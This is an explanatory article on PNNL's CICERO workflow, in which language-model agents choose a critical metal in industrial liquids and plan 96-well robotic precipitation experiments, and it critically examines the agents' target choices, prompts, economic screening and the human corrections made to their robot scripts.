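# PNNL's AI agents for recovering critical minerals from industrial waste

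## What PNNL announced and the ideas behind it

CICERO (Computer Intelligence for Critical Element Recovery and Optimization) is a laboratory workflow for finding ways to recover valuable metals from liquids that contain many metals. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington, built it from AI software, a liquid-handling robot and chemical instruments. The user gives the software an analysis of the liquid. The software picks a metal worth recovering, proposes a way to extract it with cheap chemicals and plans 96 small experiments to test the proposal. The robot does the mixing, and people and instruments carry out the remaining steps. If the results aren't good enough, a second batch follows. The end product is a recipe for that particular liquid that lists which chemicals to add and how much of each.

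PNNL tried CICERO on wastewater from oil and gas wells in Oklahoma and on two kinds of magnet dissolved in acid. It aimed to recover magnesium from the wastewater, samarium from one kind of magnet, and neodymium and praseodymium from the other. The US government counts all four as critical minerals, meaning it judges them important to the economy or security and at risk of short supply.

### The announcement

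Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues posted a preprint, *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* (2026), on 16 March. *Materials Horizons*, a Royal Society of Chemistry journal, had received the manuscript four days earlier. It accepted the paper on 5 May and published the final version (Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues, 2026) under the same title on 21 May. PNNL issued a press release, *AI Speeds Selective and High-Yield Recovery of Critical Minerals from Industrial Waste* (2026), on 27 May.

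Elias Nakouzi and Maxim Ziatdinov lead the project. Nakouzi is a materials scientist who specializes in separating materials. Ziatdinov is a physical scientist whose research combines AI, data science and instrument control, and he works on SciLink, the PNNL software platform that CICERO runs on. Nakouzi told PNNL's press office that the team built and ran the workflow within a few months, and he credited the laboratory's years of earlier work in chemistry, separations and geosciences.

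The press release leads with speed, saying the work takes days instead of the months or years that manual experiments take. It also calls the magnets "spent", though the team bought them from magnet retailers. The trade site Mining.com retold the release in *US deploys AI agents to speed critical minerals recovery* and added that such recovery could reduce dependence on new mines, which goes further than PNNL did. The scientific paper has a narrower aim than this coverage suggests. Ritchhart and colleagues write that they wanted to quickly find a good version of a known kind of chemistry for each particular liquid, not to develop new separation chemistry.

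PNNL paid for most of this work itself through Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a program that lets national laboratories fund research they choose. One internal initiative, on separations, covered the samples and experiments. A second, on autonomous learning, covered data processing, and a third covered setting up the automated instruments. Seed money from the same program supported SciLink's early development, and the Department of Energy's Office of Science also supported the platform, according to the press release. No outside companies are listed among the funders, but *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026), a feature PNNL published on 10 March, described the team as already working with industry partners on magnets and oilfield wastewater.

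### Critical minerals and the US supply

"Critical mineral" is a legal category in the United States. The Energy Act of 2020 defines critical minerals as those that are essential to economic or national security, have a supply chain vulnerable to disruption, and serve a function in manufacturing whose loss would have significant consequences. The US Geological Survey (USGS) maintains the list. For the current edition, *Final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025), the agency modeled more than 1,200 possible disruptions to foreign trade in 84 minerals and estimated the damage to 402 industries. It also looked for minerals whose supply depends on a single domestic producer. The list's 60 entries include magnesium, samarium, neodymium and praseodymium, along with several other ingredients of the magnets, such as cobalt and boron.

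The Department of Energy has its own list, from 2023, with a narrower test based on whether energy technologies depend on the material. According to *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the list has two parts. Magnesium, neodymium and praseodymium are among the "critical materials for energy" in the first. Samarium appears only in the second, which repeats the critical minerals that the Interior Department had already designated. The Department of Energy is revising its list and asked for public comment in June 2025, but its March 2026 chart, *The Elements of Critical Minerals and Materials*, still rested on the 2023 assessment. The difference between the two departments' lists matters a little for CICERO because the team gave its AI agents the Department of Energy's assessment to read.

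Samarium, neodymium and praseodymium are rare earth elements, a family of 17 chemically similar metals. Their largest use worldwide is in magnets. Neodymium and praseodymium go into strong neodymium-iron-boron magnets, while samarium goes into aerospace magnets and is also used in nuclear reactors. Despite the name "rare earth", the United States has plenty of ore. According to the *Mineral Commodity Summaries* that USGS published in February 2026, American mines produced about 51,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, out of roughly 390,000 tons worldwide, and the country exports more concentrated ore than it imports. The shortage is in the compounds and metals made from ore. The country produced only about 8,900 tons of these that year and used about 27,000, relying on imports for 67% of its consumption. China supplied 71% of these imports between 2021 and 2024, and some of the imports from Malaysia,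 Japan and Estonia also began as Chinese material.

Samarium is also one of seven rare earths on which China placed export controls in April 2025. China added five more in October, then suspended the October rules for a year in November. On 9 November 2026 it extended that suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The original suspension left the April rules in force, although China began issuing general licenses to selected exporters. Neodymium and praseodymium are in neither group.

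The metals rank quite differently by price. In 2025 a kilogram of mixed neodymium-praseodymium oxide cost about $69 on average, and a kilogram of samarium oxide cost $2.82, so a program that ranked metals by market value alone would place samarium near the bottom. The US government still wants both kinds of magnet material in reserve. Its stockpile plans for fiscal year 2025, as listed by USGS, allowed for buying up to 60 tons of samarium-cobalt alloy, along with 450 tons of neodymium-type magnet block and 300 tons of the mixed oxide.

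Magnesium, by contrast, is abundant. *Magnesium Metal* (Londono, 2026), another chapter of the USGS summaries, describes the resources as ranging "from large to virtually unlimited"; seawater alone holds enormous amounts. But the only US smelter for primary magnesium metal, on the Great Salt Lake in Utah, stopped production in 2022 after equipment failures, and its operator filed for bankruptcy protection in September 2025. The country now relies on imports for more than 75% of its magnesium metal, most of which goes into castings for cars and into aluminum alloys.

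CICERO's product would first enter the market for magnesium compounds, which is separate from the market for the metal, because the workflow yields magnesium hydroxide. Companies in California, Delaware, Michigan and Utah still recover magnesium compounds from seawater or brine (Londono, 2026, *Magnesium Compounds*), which is chemically close to what PNNL did with oilfield wastewater. Imports still covered 59% of consumption in 2025. China supplied 58% of all imported magnesium compounds in 2021–24, but Mexico was the main foreign source of the hydroxide, at 61%. The case for a new domestic source of magnesium hydroxide is thus weaker than the headline figures for magnesium make it look.

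The weak point for all four metals is processing more than raw material, and federal money has been going to processing. On 19 May 2026, eight days before PNNL's press release, the Department of Energy (2026) announced $45.7 million for 19 projects to develop pilot-scale facilities for processing magnesium and rare earths. In August it announced another $162 million for nine projects to recover critical materials from industrial feedstocks (*DOE's Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation Announces $162 Million*, 2026).

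### Getting one metal out of a mixture

CICERO's feedstocks, the liquids from which metals are to be recovered, were produced water and leachate. Produced water is the salty water that comes up with oil and gas. A leachate is the liquid made by dissolving a solid in acid, in this case a crushed magnet in sulfuric acid. In both, the metals are ions, which are electrically charged atoms dispersed through the water.

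The team used inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry (ICP-MS) to find out what a feedstock contains. The instrument sprays a diluted sample into an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, which breaks the sample down into ions. It then sorts the ions by mass and counts them, producing a table of elements and their concentrations. The team used ICP-MS on both the raw feedstock and the solids that the experiments produced.

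The separation relies on selective precipitation, which means adding a chemical that turns one dissolved metal into a solid while the others stay dissolved. For instance, sodium hydroxide turns dissolved magnesium into solid magnesium hydroxide and leaves sodium in the water. A centrifuge or filter can then collect the solid. Industry already uses precipitation widely because it needs little energy, works with ordinary chemicals and scales up well.

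In the preprint, Ritchhart and colleagues wrote that well-tuned precipitation "can outcompete" more sophisticated methods, such as membranes, porous crystals and molecules that bind one metal in preference to others. They dropped that claim from the journal version, where they concede that engineered materials do well when the wanted metal is dilute, when the product has to be very pure or when the competing metals behave alike. They defend precipitation as a simple option that performs reasonably well once energy and cost are considered. The revised position is more believable. It also implies that neodymium and praseodymium, which behave alike, are likely to be hard to separate by precipitation.

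The main weakness of precipitation is that the solid is seldom pure. As it forms, it can trap bits of foreign material, called inclusions. Ions of another metal can also replace the wanted metal in the crystal, forming a solid solution, a single solid with both metals mixed through it. Rinsing removes impurities on the surface of the grains but does little about those inside, so the product needs further purification.

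Real feedstocks make this worse. Their composition depends on their source and how they were treated, so a recipe that works for one well or batch of magnets may not work for the next. They often contain several metals with similar chemistry, and the unwanted ones can be far more abundant than the wanted one. The Oklahoma water, for example, held about seven times as much calcium as magnesium by weight, and the two metals are chemically similar.

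Speciation models, which estimate the forms that each dissolved metal takes at a given acidity, and crystal growth models, which describe how solids build up from a solution, can help chemists calculate the right dose for a simple mixture. Ritchhart and colleagues judge that these models cannot predict the composition of the solid that forms from a complex feedstock. Chemists must instead use trial and error over a large number of combinations (which chemical, how concentrated, in what order, for how long), so PNNL uses a robot that can run many trials at once and software that can choose them.

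### Three ways to score a recipe

Each trial yields a small amount of solid, and the team judges it by three numbers.

- **Purity** is the target metal's share of all the metal atoms in the solid, in mol%, which simply means a percentage by number of atoms.
- **Yield** is the share of the target metal in the feedstock that ends up in the solid.
- **The separation factor** compares two metals. It is their ratio in the solid divided by their ratio in the feedstock. A value of 1 means no separation at all.

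An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a liquid contains 1,000 atoms of a wanted metal and 3,000 atoms of an unwanted one, and a chemist tries three doses of the same chemical.

| Dose | Wanted atoms in the solid | Unwanted atoms in the solid | Purity | Yield | Separation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 2 | 99% | 20% | 300 |
| Medium | 900 | 100 | 90% | 90% | 27 |
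| Large | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% | 100% | 1 |

With the medium dose, the solid contains 900 wanted atoms and 100 unwanted ones, a ratio of 9. The ratio in the starting liquid is 1,000 to 3,000, or one third, and dividing 9 by one third gives 27. The small dose gives a product that is 99% pure but leaves four fifths of the wanted metal behind. The large dose recovers 100% of the wanted metal but also all the unwanted atoms, so the solid has the same make-up as the starting liquid. A report that gave only the small dose's purity or only the large dose's recovery would make either recipe look excellent.

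Purity and the separation factor rise together in this table, as they always do for two metals in a single liquid. The separation factor measures how well the chemistry discriminates between the two metals, but purity also depends on the proportion of the wanted metal in the starting liquid. If that metal made up only 1 atom in 100 of the feedstock, a separation factor of 27 would produce a solid of about 21% purity, compared with the 90% above.

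Purity in this sense also excludes everything that is not a metal. Magnesium hydroxide with no other metal in it counts as 100 mol% pure, although magnesium makes up only about 42% of its weight and the rest is oxygen and hydrogen. Any water left in the solid isn't counted either. The figure is a fair measure of how well magnesium was separated from other metals, but it is not the percentage of magnesium in the product by weight.

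In the supplementary information to the preprint, Ritchhart and colleagues explain that they used purity to guide the agents in the magnet trials. They also multiplied the separation factor by the yield as a rough stand-in for economic value, and left a proper economic score for later work. In the invented example, this stand-in is 60 for the small dose and about 24 for the medium one, so it would rank the small dose first even though that recipe throws away most of the metal.

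### AI agents and the six steps

CICERO's software consists of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results. The tools can be a search through scientific papers, statistical software or a laboratory instrument. All of CICERO's agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the team designed SciLink so that users can substitute another model.

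Ritchhart and colleagues give two reasons for this design. A language model by itself lacks the specialized knowledge that much laboratory research needs, so SciLink supplies it with papers and technical reports. Laboratory automation software has built-in knowledge of its instruments, but adapting it to a new problem takes a lot of programming. With agents, a chemist can change the plan by typing an instruction in English.

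They also chose the problem to suit their tools. Precipitation with common chemicals mainly involves measuring out liquids in different proportions, which a robot can already do, and the relevant chemistry is well covered in the literature. The choice was sensible, but success on this problem would be little evidence of how well the agents would handle chemistry that nobody has written about.

The workflow has six steps:

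1. **Diagnose.** Researchers analyze the feedstock by ICP-MS to learn which elements it contains and in what concentrations.
2. **Evaluate.** The Planning Agent, SciLink's agent for choosing targets and designing experiments, selects a metal by weighing its value, concentration, criticality and likely purity after recovery.
3. **Hypothesize.** The Planning Agent proposes one or more ways to precipitate that metal using only commodity chemicals, such as simple acids and bases, oxalic acid or sodium bicarbonate.
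4. **Experiment.** The Planning Agent turns the proposal into 96 trials and writes the code with which the robot mixes them in a 96-well plate, a plastic tray with one small well per trial, before a person takes the plate through washing and on to ICP-MS.
5. **Process results.** A script that the team had written and checked beforehand, not an AI agent, converts the instrument's files into the composition of each solid.
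6. **Refine.** The purity and yield determine whether the recipe is good enough or needs another round, which the Planning Agent can design afresh or with the help of Bayesian optimization, a method that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next experiments.

The loop normally runs from the sixth step back to the fourth. A researcher can prompt the Planning Agent to target a different metal, but the agent does not yet return to the second or third step on its own when results are poor. Ritchhart and colleagues see a real risk that a poor first hypothesis could confine every later experiment to a narrow range of conditions, and that the agents would find it hard to reason their way out. They expect to include both steps in the loop in a later version, but for now the results depend heavily on the agent's first choice of metal.

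## How the agents choose which metal to recover

### Two bought magnets and one real waste

Only one of CICERO's three test materials, the produced water from Oklahoma, was actual waste. Ritchhart and colleagues don't name the well or rock formation it came from, and they don't mention filtering or otherwise treating it before the experiments. For the magnets, their supplementary information even lists the retailers' part numbers.

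The samarium came from small discs of SmCo5, an alloy with five cobalt atoms for every samarium atom. To demagnetize the discs, the team sealed them under vacuum in a quartz tube and held them at 700 °C for two hours. The team then ground them by hand with a mortar and pestle for about ten minutes, stirred four grams of the powder into 200 milliliters of 2 M sulfuric acid (about 196 grams of acid per liter) for 72 hours at room temperature, and drew the liquid off the undissolved solid.

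The neodymium magnets were quarter-inch cubes of grade N42. The team heated them to 650 °C for two hours, milled them for an hour and stirred the powder for three days in acid of the same strength. This time they used 100 grams of powder per liter instead of 20, so the resulting liquid was far more concentrated.

Buying new magnets made the problem easier than recycling scrap would be. Each batch was a single alloy from a single supplier, so the chemists knew roughly what the liquid would contain before they measured it. Real scrap comes from motors, hard drives and loudspeakers, often with glue and bits of steel attached, and a recycler may have several alloys in one bin. The recipe must also avoid recovering any contaminants that dissolve. Ritchhart and colleagues present the variability of real feedstocks as a main reason for using AI here, but a trial on one grade of magnet from one supplier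 doesn't test how well CICERO handles that variability. An advantage of bought magnets is that another laboratory can order the same ones and repeat the trial.

The team doesn't say whether the magnets were coated. Neodymium magnets corrode easily, so retailers usually sell them with nickel plating, and a plated cube would have put some nickel into the acid. The paper mentions no nickel in the leachate, so either there was none or the team didn't think it worth reporting.

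The table gives the composition of each liquid, as far as Ritchhart and colleagues report it, in parts per million (ppm). A concentration of 1,000 ppm is roughly one gram per liter.

| Feedstock | Metals the agent chose | Other elements reported |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma produced water | Magnesium 1,840 ppm | Calcium over 13,000 ppm, sodium over 6,000, strontium 450, barium 2; copper present, amount not given |
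| Samarium-cobalt leachate | Samarium, 21.9% of metal atoms | Cobalt, most of the rest |
| Neodymium-iron-boron leachate | Neodymium 23,800 ppm, praseodymium 5,900 ppm | Iron 62,000 ppm, boron 920, cobalt 470, dysprosium 27, terbium 16 |

The list for the water is probably incomplete. For example, it leaves out lithium, the metal that companies most often look for in oilfield brines.

The following calculations are not in the paper. Magnesium makes up at most about 11% of the metal atoms listed for the water. In the neodymium leachate, about 84% of the metal atoms are iron and about 16% are neodymium or praseodymium. The seven concentrations reported for that leachate add up to about 93 grams per liter, and 100 grams of powder were added per liter, so nearly all of the magnet must have dissolved.

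The samarium leachate matches its magnet less closely. Samarium makes up one in six atoms of SmCo5, or 16.7%, but its share in the liquid was 21.9%. Some of the cobalt may have stayed in the undissolved solid, though the team doesn't discuss the difference. Because of such differences, the liquid needs to be measured even when the seller provides the magnet's formula.

ICP-MS also can't measure how acidic a liquid is. Dissolving four grams of SmCo5 uses up only about 15% of the acid in 200 milliliters, again by a calculation that isn't in the paper. Neutralizing the leftover acid takes a lot of base, which costs money. The agent's economic screening started from the list of elements, which doesn't include this expense.

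### How the agent looks things up

SciLink supplies its language model with specialist knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique that finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. It works in four steps:

1. The software splits each paper, report or manual into short passages, called chunks.
2. It converts every chunk into a long list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It stores these lists in an index. SciLink builds its indexes with FAISS, a search library from Facebook.
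3. When a user sets a task, the software converts the task into numbers in the same way and looks up the chunks whose numbers are closest.
4. It adds those chunks to the prompt, and the language model writes its answer with them in view.

The documentation for SciLink includes a sample session in which a user asks for a plan to extract lithium from brine, based on a folder of papers. The software retrieves eight chunks of text from the papers, and the agent proposes raising the pH to between 10 and 11 so that magnesium hydroxide forms and the lithium stays dissolved. Eight chunks could be a very small part of the folder. If the search misses an important passage, perhaps because its wording differs from the user's, that passage won't influence the plan.

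Ritchhart and colleagues say that the agent's hypotheses and economic screenings are "traceable to the source documents", so a chemist can check them against the original passages. Traceability doesn't guarantee that the agent drew the right conclusions from those passages or that it was given the right documents.

The Planning Agent has two separate knowledge bases. One holds scientific material such as papers, reports and user manuals. The other holds program code and its documentation, which the agent needs when it writes instructions for the robot. According to Ritchhart and colleagues, keeping them apart lets the software split each kind of text in a way that suits it. The software can cut a paper between paragraphs and the text will still make sense, but half of a computer function is of little use. Both knowledge bases can also take in new documents without reprocessing the old ones.

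This design follows advice from an earlier paper, *Operationalizing Serendipity*, in which Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) introduced SciLink as a tool for analyzing microscope images and other measurements of materials. They found it best to give an agent the documentation for any unusual tool or method, either at the start of a request or through retrieval. They also preferred to leave numerical analysis to specialized programs and use the language model to reason about the results, since a general-purpose model can be inaccurate with raw data.

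CICERO's economic screening follows the second piece of advice less closely. The team asked the agent itself to analyze the table of concentrations and doesn't describe a separate program to calculate what each metal in the liquid is worth. PNNL now says SciLink's agents can write and run code to query tables, which would suit this job, but the paper doesn't say whether the agent did so here.

SciLink also saves a record of each project. A language model retains nothing between requests, so without a record it would start every round from nothing. The Planning Agent's record contains the objective, the history of earlier rounds, the experimental plans and the scientific reasons for them, the code, the experimental results and any comments from people. The agent that handles Bayesian optimization has a similar file, so researchers can shut the program down while they wait for laboratory results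 and then resume from the same point.

### What the team asked and what the agent picked

For the economic screening, the team gave the agent the ICP-MS results, the Department of Energy's assessment of critical materials, an image of a "criticality matrix" and the "PWS database", which they don't explain. A criticality matrix is a chart that plots each material's importance against its supply risk.

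The agent received the same short prompt for all three liquids, an instruction to work out which of the measured critical materials had "concentrations that might be economically interesting for recovery, considering their market value". This wording excludes any valuable metal that isn't a critical material, however much of it the liquid contains.

The agent's answer then went into a second prompt, which asked for a simple chemical process to recover "the most promising material from the water sample". The team presumably wrote that wording for the produced water and reused it for the dissolved magnets, where the incorrect term "water sample" did no obvious harm.

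In the produced water, the agent chose magnesium. It noted that copper was worth more per atom, but preferred magnesium because it was abundant and would be cost-effective to recover. The preprint calls copper and some other components "more valuable", while the journal version calls them "possibly more valuable".

The choice of magnesium over copper is easy to defend. The total value of a metal in the water is its price per kilogram multiplied by the number of kilograms present. If copper sold for ten times as much per kilogram as magnesium, the water would need to hold more than 184 ppm of copper for its copper to be worth more than its magnesium. Copper in oilfield brines is normally a trace metal, far below that level. Comparing the two metals per atom also makes copper look more valuable than comparing them by weight, which is how they are sold, because a copper atom weighs 2.6 times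 as much as a magnesium atom. Precipitation also works poorly for very dilute metals.

The agent reasoned similarly about the dissolved neodymium magnet. It picked neodymium and praseodymium as its main targets and listed dysprosium, terbium and cobalt as possible co-products. Dysprosium and terbium are much more expensive per kilogram than neodymium, but the liquid held nearly 900 times as much neodymium as dysprosium. The agent planned to leave the iron and boron behind. The US Geological Survey added boron to its list of critical minerals in 2025, but the agent read a Department of Energy assessment from 2023. A newer document might have led it to treat boron as a possible co-product, so whoever chooses the documents has some influence over the choice of metal.

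The agent named both samarium and cobalt as valuable but, puzzlingly, made samarium the primary target. If the rest of the metal was all cobalt, the liquid held about 1.4 times as much cobalt as samarium by weight. Cobalt also sells for several times as much per kilogram as samarium oxide, so it ranks higher on both of the criteria in the prompt. In its own assessment, the Department of Energy counts cobalt, but not samarium, among its "critical materials for energy".

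The agent didn't simply rank the metals by market value, but Ritchhart and colleagues don't give its reason for choosing samarium in the paper. There is a decent chemical case for the choice. The liquid contains only two main metals, so removing one as a solid leaves a purer solution of the other, and it makes sense to remove the scarcer one. Turning all the samarium into hydroxide would also take less than half as much base as doing the same with all the cobalt (calculated here from the atomic proportions, not by the team). The agent may have reasoned this way, or it may have relied on something else it had read about samarium, such as China's export controls.

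### What the screening leaves out

Ritchhart and colleagues call this step a "preliminary technoeconomic analysis" and say that it steers the work toward processes worth pursuing given real costs, markets and limits on scaling up. The published prompt covers concentration and market value but not the cost of chemicals, equipment, energy, labor or waste disposal. But SciLink may add its own instructions to what the user types, and an agent can discuss costs without being asked. The remark that magnesium is cost-effective to recover suggests that this agent considered costs in some form.

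The paper reports which metals the agent preferred, but neither it nor the text of the supplementary information gives any cost, price or revenue figures from the agent's economic analyses. The complete analyses are in separate data files that accompany the supplementary information.

Guidance from ARPA-E (2025), the Department of Energy agency that funds early-stage energy technology, describes a much more detailed analysis. At the middle of its three levels, a developer estimates fixed and variable costs, including labor and materials, and projects revenue, then calculates the present value of future cash flows and the point at which sales would cover costs. The top level adds optimistic, pessimistic and most likely scenarios. A first screening of a liquid that nobody has yet tried to separate can't reasonably be expected to include all this, but the gap is large enough that "economic screening"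 is best read as meaning a sensible shortlist of metals.

Another limit is that CICERO does its economic screening before it proposes a method. The screening can show whether a metal looks worth recovering, but not how much sodium hydroxide the recipe will need, how much of the metal will end up in the solid or how pure the solid will be. PNNL says that CICERO provides a first assessment of whether "the method is economically feasible and scalable", but an assessment of the method would have to come after the experiments. The team doesn't report running one, so the costs of chemicals and the prices of the products still have to be worked out.

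A better economic model could change the recipes as well as the choice of metal. In their supplementary information, Ritchhart and colleagues note that a product's value doesn't rise in proportion to its purity. A buyer may pay little for a product that is 90% pure and far more for one that is 99% pure, or may pay nothing extra above a certain purity. They write that their current agents could use a score that accounts for this, and that doing so could lead to different results, but they left it outside the study.

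### How hard the choices were

All three choices are reasonable, but two of them were easy. A samarium-cobalt magnet contains two metals worth recovering, and the rare earths are the obvious target in a neodymium magnet. Only the produced water offered a real choice, and there the agent chose magnesium, a metal its makers knew well. In *Flow-gel approach enables rapid extraction of pure magnesium phase from seawater*, Butreddy, Ritchhart and colleagues had already extracted magnesium with a gel containing sodium hydroxide, working with a commercial seawater salt mix. Nakouzi also led that work. SciLink's documentation includes a line of sample code in which the user's objective is to screen "precipitation conditions for magnesium recovery".

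The trial therefore provides little evidence of whether the agent can find an opportunity that its makers would have missed. The team did not necessarily steer it toward magnesium, since magnesium hydroxide is textbook chemistry and any competent model would probably suggest it.

The team also reports just one choice for each liquid. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so these results don't show whether the agent picks samarium every time or only in some runs. The team did not ask chemists to choose targets from the same tables without seeing the agent's answers. A more demanding test would use a liquid in which two or three metals were close in value, then change the prices to see whether the agent changed its choice. Each run would need only the table and the documents, with no laboratory work.

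### Choosing again after the results

Ritchhart and colleagues plan a later version in which the agent could respond to a round of results by switching to a different critical material or trying another way of extracting the same one. They expect this to reveal metals that the agent passed over at first but that became worth recovering as results came in. Ziatdinov similarly told PNNL's press office that it may become possible to target more materials in a broader range of feedstocks.

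The idea is good, partly because collecting the data takes almost no extra work. ICP-MS measures the unwanted metals in each solid along with the wanted one, so a batch of 96 experiments aimed at samarium also shows where the cobalt went. The agent could use that to judge whether cobalt is worth recovering from the remaining liquid. It could also replace its early guesses about purity and chemical use with measured values, which would bring the economic screening closer to the method assessment that the press release describes.

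For now, people choose which metal to recover. In the journal version, Ritchhart and colleagues write that they "opted to prompt" the agent to work on separating the rare earths from each other, although they later describe the agent as "finding better value" in that separation once the iron had been removed. The published prompt shows that the researchers set the goal. In it, they told the agent that the first round had been an attempt to isolate neodymium and asked for a plan to purify the neodymium material further. The agent then worked out how to do this.

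The choice of metal is also likely to get harder. PNNL's Critical Materials Separations Laboratory now runs on CICERO, which its team uses to plan separations for new feedstocks. The laboratory's methods include electrochemical, magnetic and biomolecular techniques as well as precipitation. Some of these may suit metals that are too dilute to precipitate economically, such as the copper in the Oklahoma water. An agent that could use all of these methods would have to compare combinations of metal and method, which would require more information than concentrations and market prices.

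## How a chemical idea becomes 96 robot experiments

### From hypothesis to plate

After choosing a metal, the Planning Agent writes a chemical hypothesis, a layout of what goes into each of the 96 wells, and a Python script that controls the robot as it fills them. According to PNNL, the agents had a plan for 96 experiments within a day.

The hypothesis largely determines the layout of the plate. For the Oklahoma water, the agent proposed a single chemical, sodium hydroxide, to turn the magnesium into a solid. The plan had eight doses, with 12 wells for each. For the dissolved samarium magnet, the agent proposed sodium hydroxide and sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). Bringing the liquid to a pH of about 6.5, close to neutral, was meant to change the form of the dissolved cobalt while carbonate turned the samarium into a solid. Testing two chemicals that act together requires a grid that covers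 every combination of doses. For the neodymium magnet, the agent proposed comparing sodium hydroxide with sodium oxalate, so each got half of the plate.

The researchers had already made many of the decisions in their prompt. Ritchhart and colleagues published the wording, which was the same for all three first rounds and set these conditions:

- The process had to be simple, with precipitation given as the example, and could use only commodity chemicals.
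- A well could hold at most 360 microliters (µL), roughly seven drops. The limit rose to 400 µL for the second rounds.
- Concentrations should preferably be no higher than 1 M, or one mole per liter.
- The agent should estimate how much acid or base was needed, because nobody would measure the pH.
- The doses should cover a wide range, including some at which nothing would be recovered.
- New conditions were preferable to repeats of the same one.

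An experienced chemist would give a new colleague similar instructions. The volume limit probably reflects the smaller of the laboratory's plates, whose wells hold 370 µL. The prompt ruled out many bad plans, but the agent still had to choose the chemicals, the doses and the arrangement.

Asking for doses that fail makes sense because failures show where the useful range ends. The preference for new conditions over repeats is more debatable. In a grid, a single badly filled well stands out from its neighbors, so repeats are less necessary than in a list of unrelated trials. But a mistake that affects a whole row, such as a wrong setting for one dose of sodium hydroxide, would look like a real effect of that dose.

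In the magnesium plan, the agent used 12 copies of each condition despite the prompt's instruction to include variety. Ritchhart and colleagues describe the repeats as the agent's choice and don't comment on the mismatch. The repeats did let the team check how consistent its procedure was. The plan also covered a narrow range of doses, from 1.5 to 2 units of sodium hydroxide per unit of magnesium, when magnesium hydroxide needs exactly 2. The published results include higher doses, so either the plan changed before the run or the paper describes the plan imprecisely.

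### One layout worked through

On the second samarium plate, for example, every well received 200 µL of leachate. The sodium hydroxide dose varied across the plate's eight rows and the bicarbonate dose across its 12 columns, so each of the 96 wells had a different combination. Water brought every well up to 400 µL. Otherwise, wells with more reagent would have held more liquid, and the metals in them would have been more dilute.

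The script has to convert the concentrations into volumes for the robot. The volumes below are not in the paper. They are calculated from the second round's 400 µL wells and the first round's published doses, which ranged from 12.5 to 250 mM (thousandths of a mole per liter) for sodium hydroxide and from 5 to 200 mM for bicarbonate. Both stock solutions, the prepared liquids that the robot draws from, were 1 M.

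| Doses | Leachate | Sodium hydroxide stock | Bicarbonate stock | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (12.5 and 5 mM) | 200 µL | 5 µL | 2 µL | 193 µL |
| Middling (100 and 50 mM) | 200 µL | 40 µL | 20 µL | 140 µL |
| Highest (250 and 200 mM) | 200 µL | 100 µL | 80 µL | 20 µL |

The smallest dose of bicarbonate comes to 2 µL, which is below the 5 to 1,000 µL range the robot's pipettes are rated for. The robot would need a weaker stock solution to deliver that dose reliably.

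Most of the 2 M sulfuric acid that dissolved the samarium magnet was still in the leachate. Neutralizing the acid in 200 µL of leachate would take nearly 700 µL of 1 M sodium hydroxide (a calculation that isn't in the paper), but the well has room for only 200 µL of everything else. At the published doses, no well filled with untreated leachate could have come anywhere near pH 6.5. Cobalt solids formed in many wells, and they would dissolve in strong acid, so the team probably diluted or partly neutralized the leachate first. The published description of the leachate's preparation mentions no such step. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment needs to know whether the leachate was treated, and how, and pH readings from even a few wells would have helped.

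### What people corrected in the scripts

The robot was an Opentrons Flex with a gripper and pipettes that fill one or eight wells at a time. It runs Python scripts, so the Planning Agent's code can control it directly. The researchers gave the agent a text file of requirements for the code and, in the second samarium round, another file that explained Opentrons' commands. For the second neodymium round, they also supplied the first round's script and graphs of its results, and asked the agent to judge which chemical had worked better before it planned anything new.

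People checked the agent's work and corrected it by typing comments in ordinary English. Ritchhart and colleagues call this intervention a "bare minimum" and name three corrections in the paper. Their supplementary information shows two more, with the code before and after. They present these as examples and give no total, so the error rate is unknown.

| Correction | Kind | What might have gone wrong without it |
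|---|---|---|
| A different maximum concentration for sodium oxalate | Chemical | Some of the oxalate stays undissolved, and wells get less than planned |
| A location for the trash bin | Mechanical | The script fails when the robot tries to discard a tip |
| Working volumes above 5 µL | Mechanical | The smallest doses are inaccurate |
| 200 µL tips for the two reagents, instead of 1,000 µL tips | Mechanical | Small doses are less precise |
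| A new order of dispensing | Mechanical, with chemical effects | Base meets undiluted leachate, and each well starts reacting at a different time |

The team doesn't explain the oxalate correction, but solubility is the likely reason. Sodium oxalate dissolves only to about 0.3 M in water at room temperature, so a stock solution could be within the prompt's 1 M limit and still be impossible to make. The robot would draw up cloudy liquid containing an unknown amount of oxalate, and the results would be recorded under the wrong doses. The prompt did include an instruction to consider solubilities.

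The missing trash bin was probably the least dangerous mistake. A script without a bin fails visibly, most likely when Opentrons' software simulates it before the run, and someone can add the bin and start again. Inaccurate pipetting is worse because the run finishes and produces a full set of plausible numbers. If a pipette is off by 1 µL, a 100 µL dose is wrong by 1% and a 5 µL dose by 20%. The percentage error would be largest at the low doses, where a small change in the amount of reagent can matter most.

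Changing the dispensing order also changed the chemistry. In the agent's first version, the robot completed one well at a time, adding leachate, sodium hydroxide, bicarbonate and finally water. A researcher instead had the robot add leachate to the whole plate, then water, then sodium hydroxide, then bicarbonate. The water now dilutes the leachate before any base is added, so solids are less likely to form in a concentrated patch and trap impurities. But the bicarbonate, which used to follow the sodium hydroxide almost immediately, now arrives only after the robot has worked through the plate, and cobalt hydroxide could form in that time. The researchers don't give their reason for the change, and they didn't compare the two orders.

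The published code has another weakness, which none of the published comments mention. If the two reagents total more than 200 µL, the first version sets the water to zero and continues without a warning, so the well ends up fuller than planned. This never happens at the doses in the table above, but it could with a wider range, and a well might overflow into its neighbors.

Fixing the trash bin problem takes no knowledge of chemistry, and a simulator could catch it instead of a person. Recognizing the oxalate limit, however, requires someone to know how the substance behaves or think to look it up. Ritchhart and colleagues acknowledge that supervising the agents' scientific output will matter more as the problems move beyond well-documented chemistry.

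### An older model and a newer SciLink

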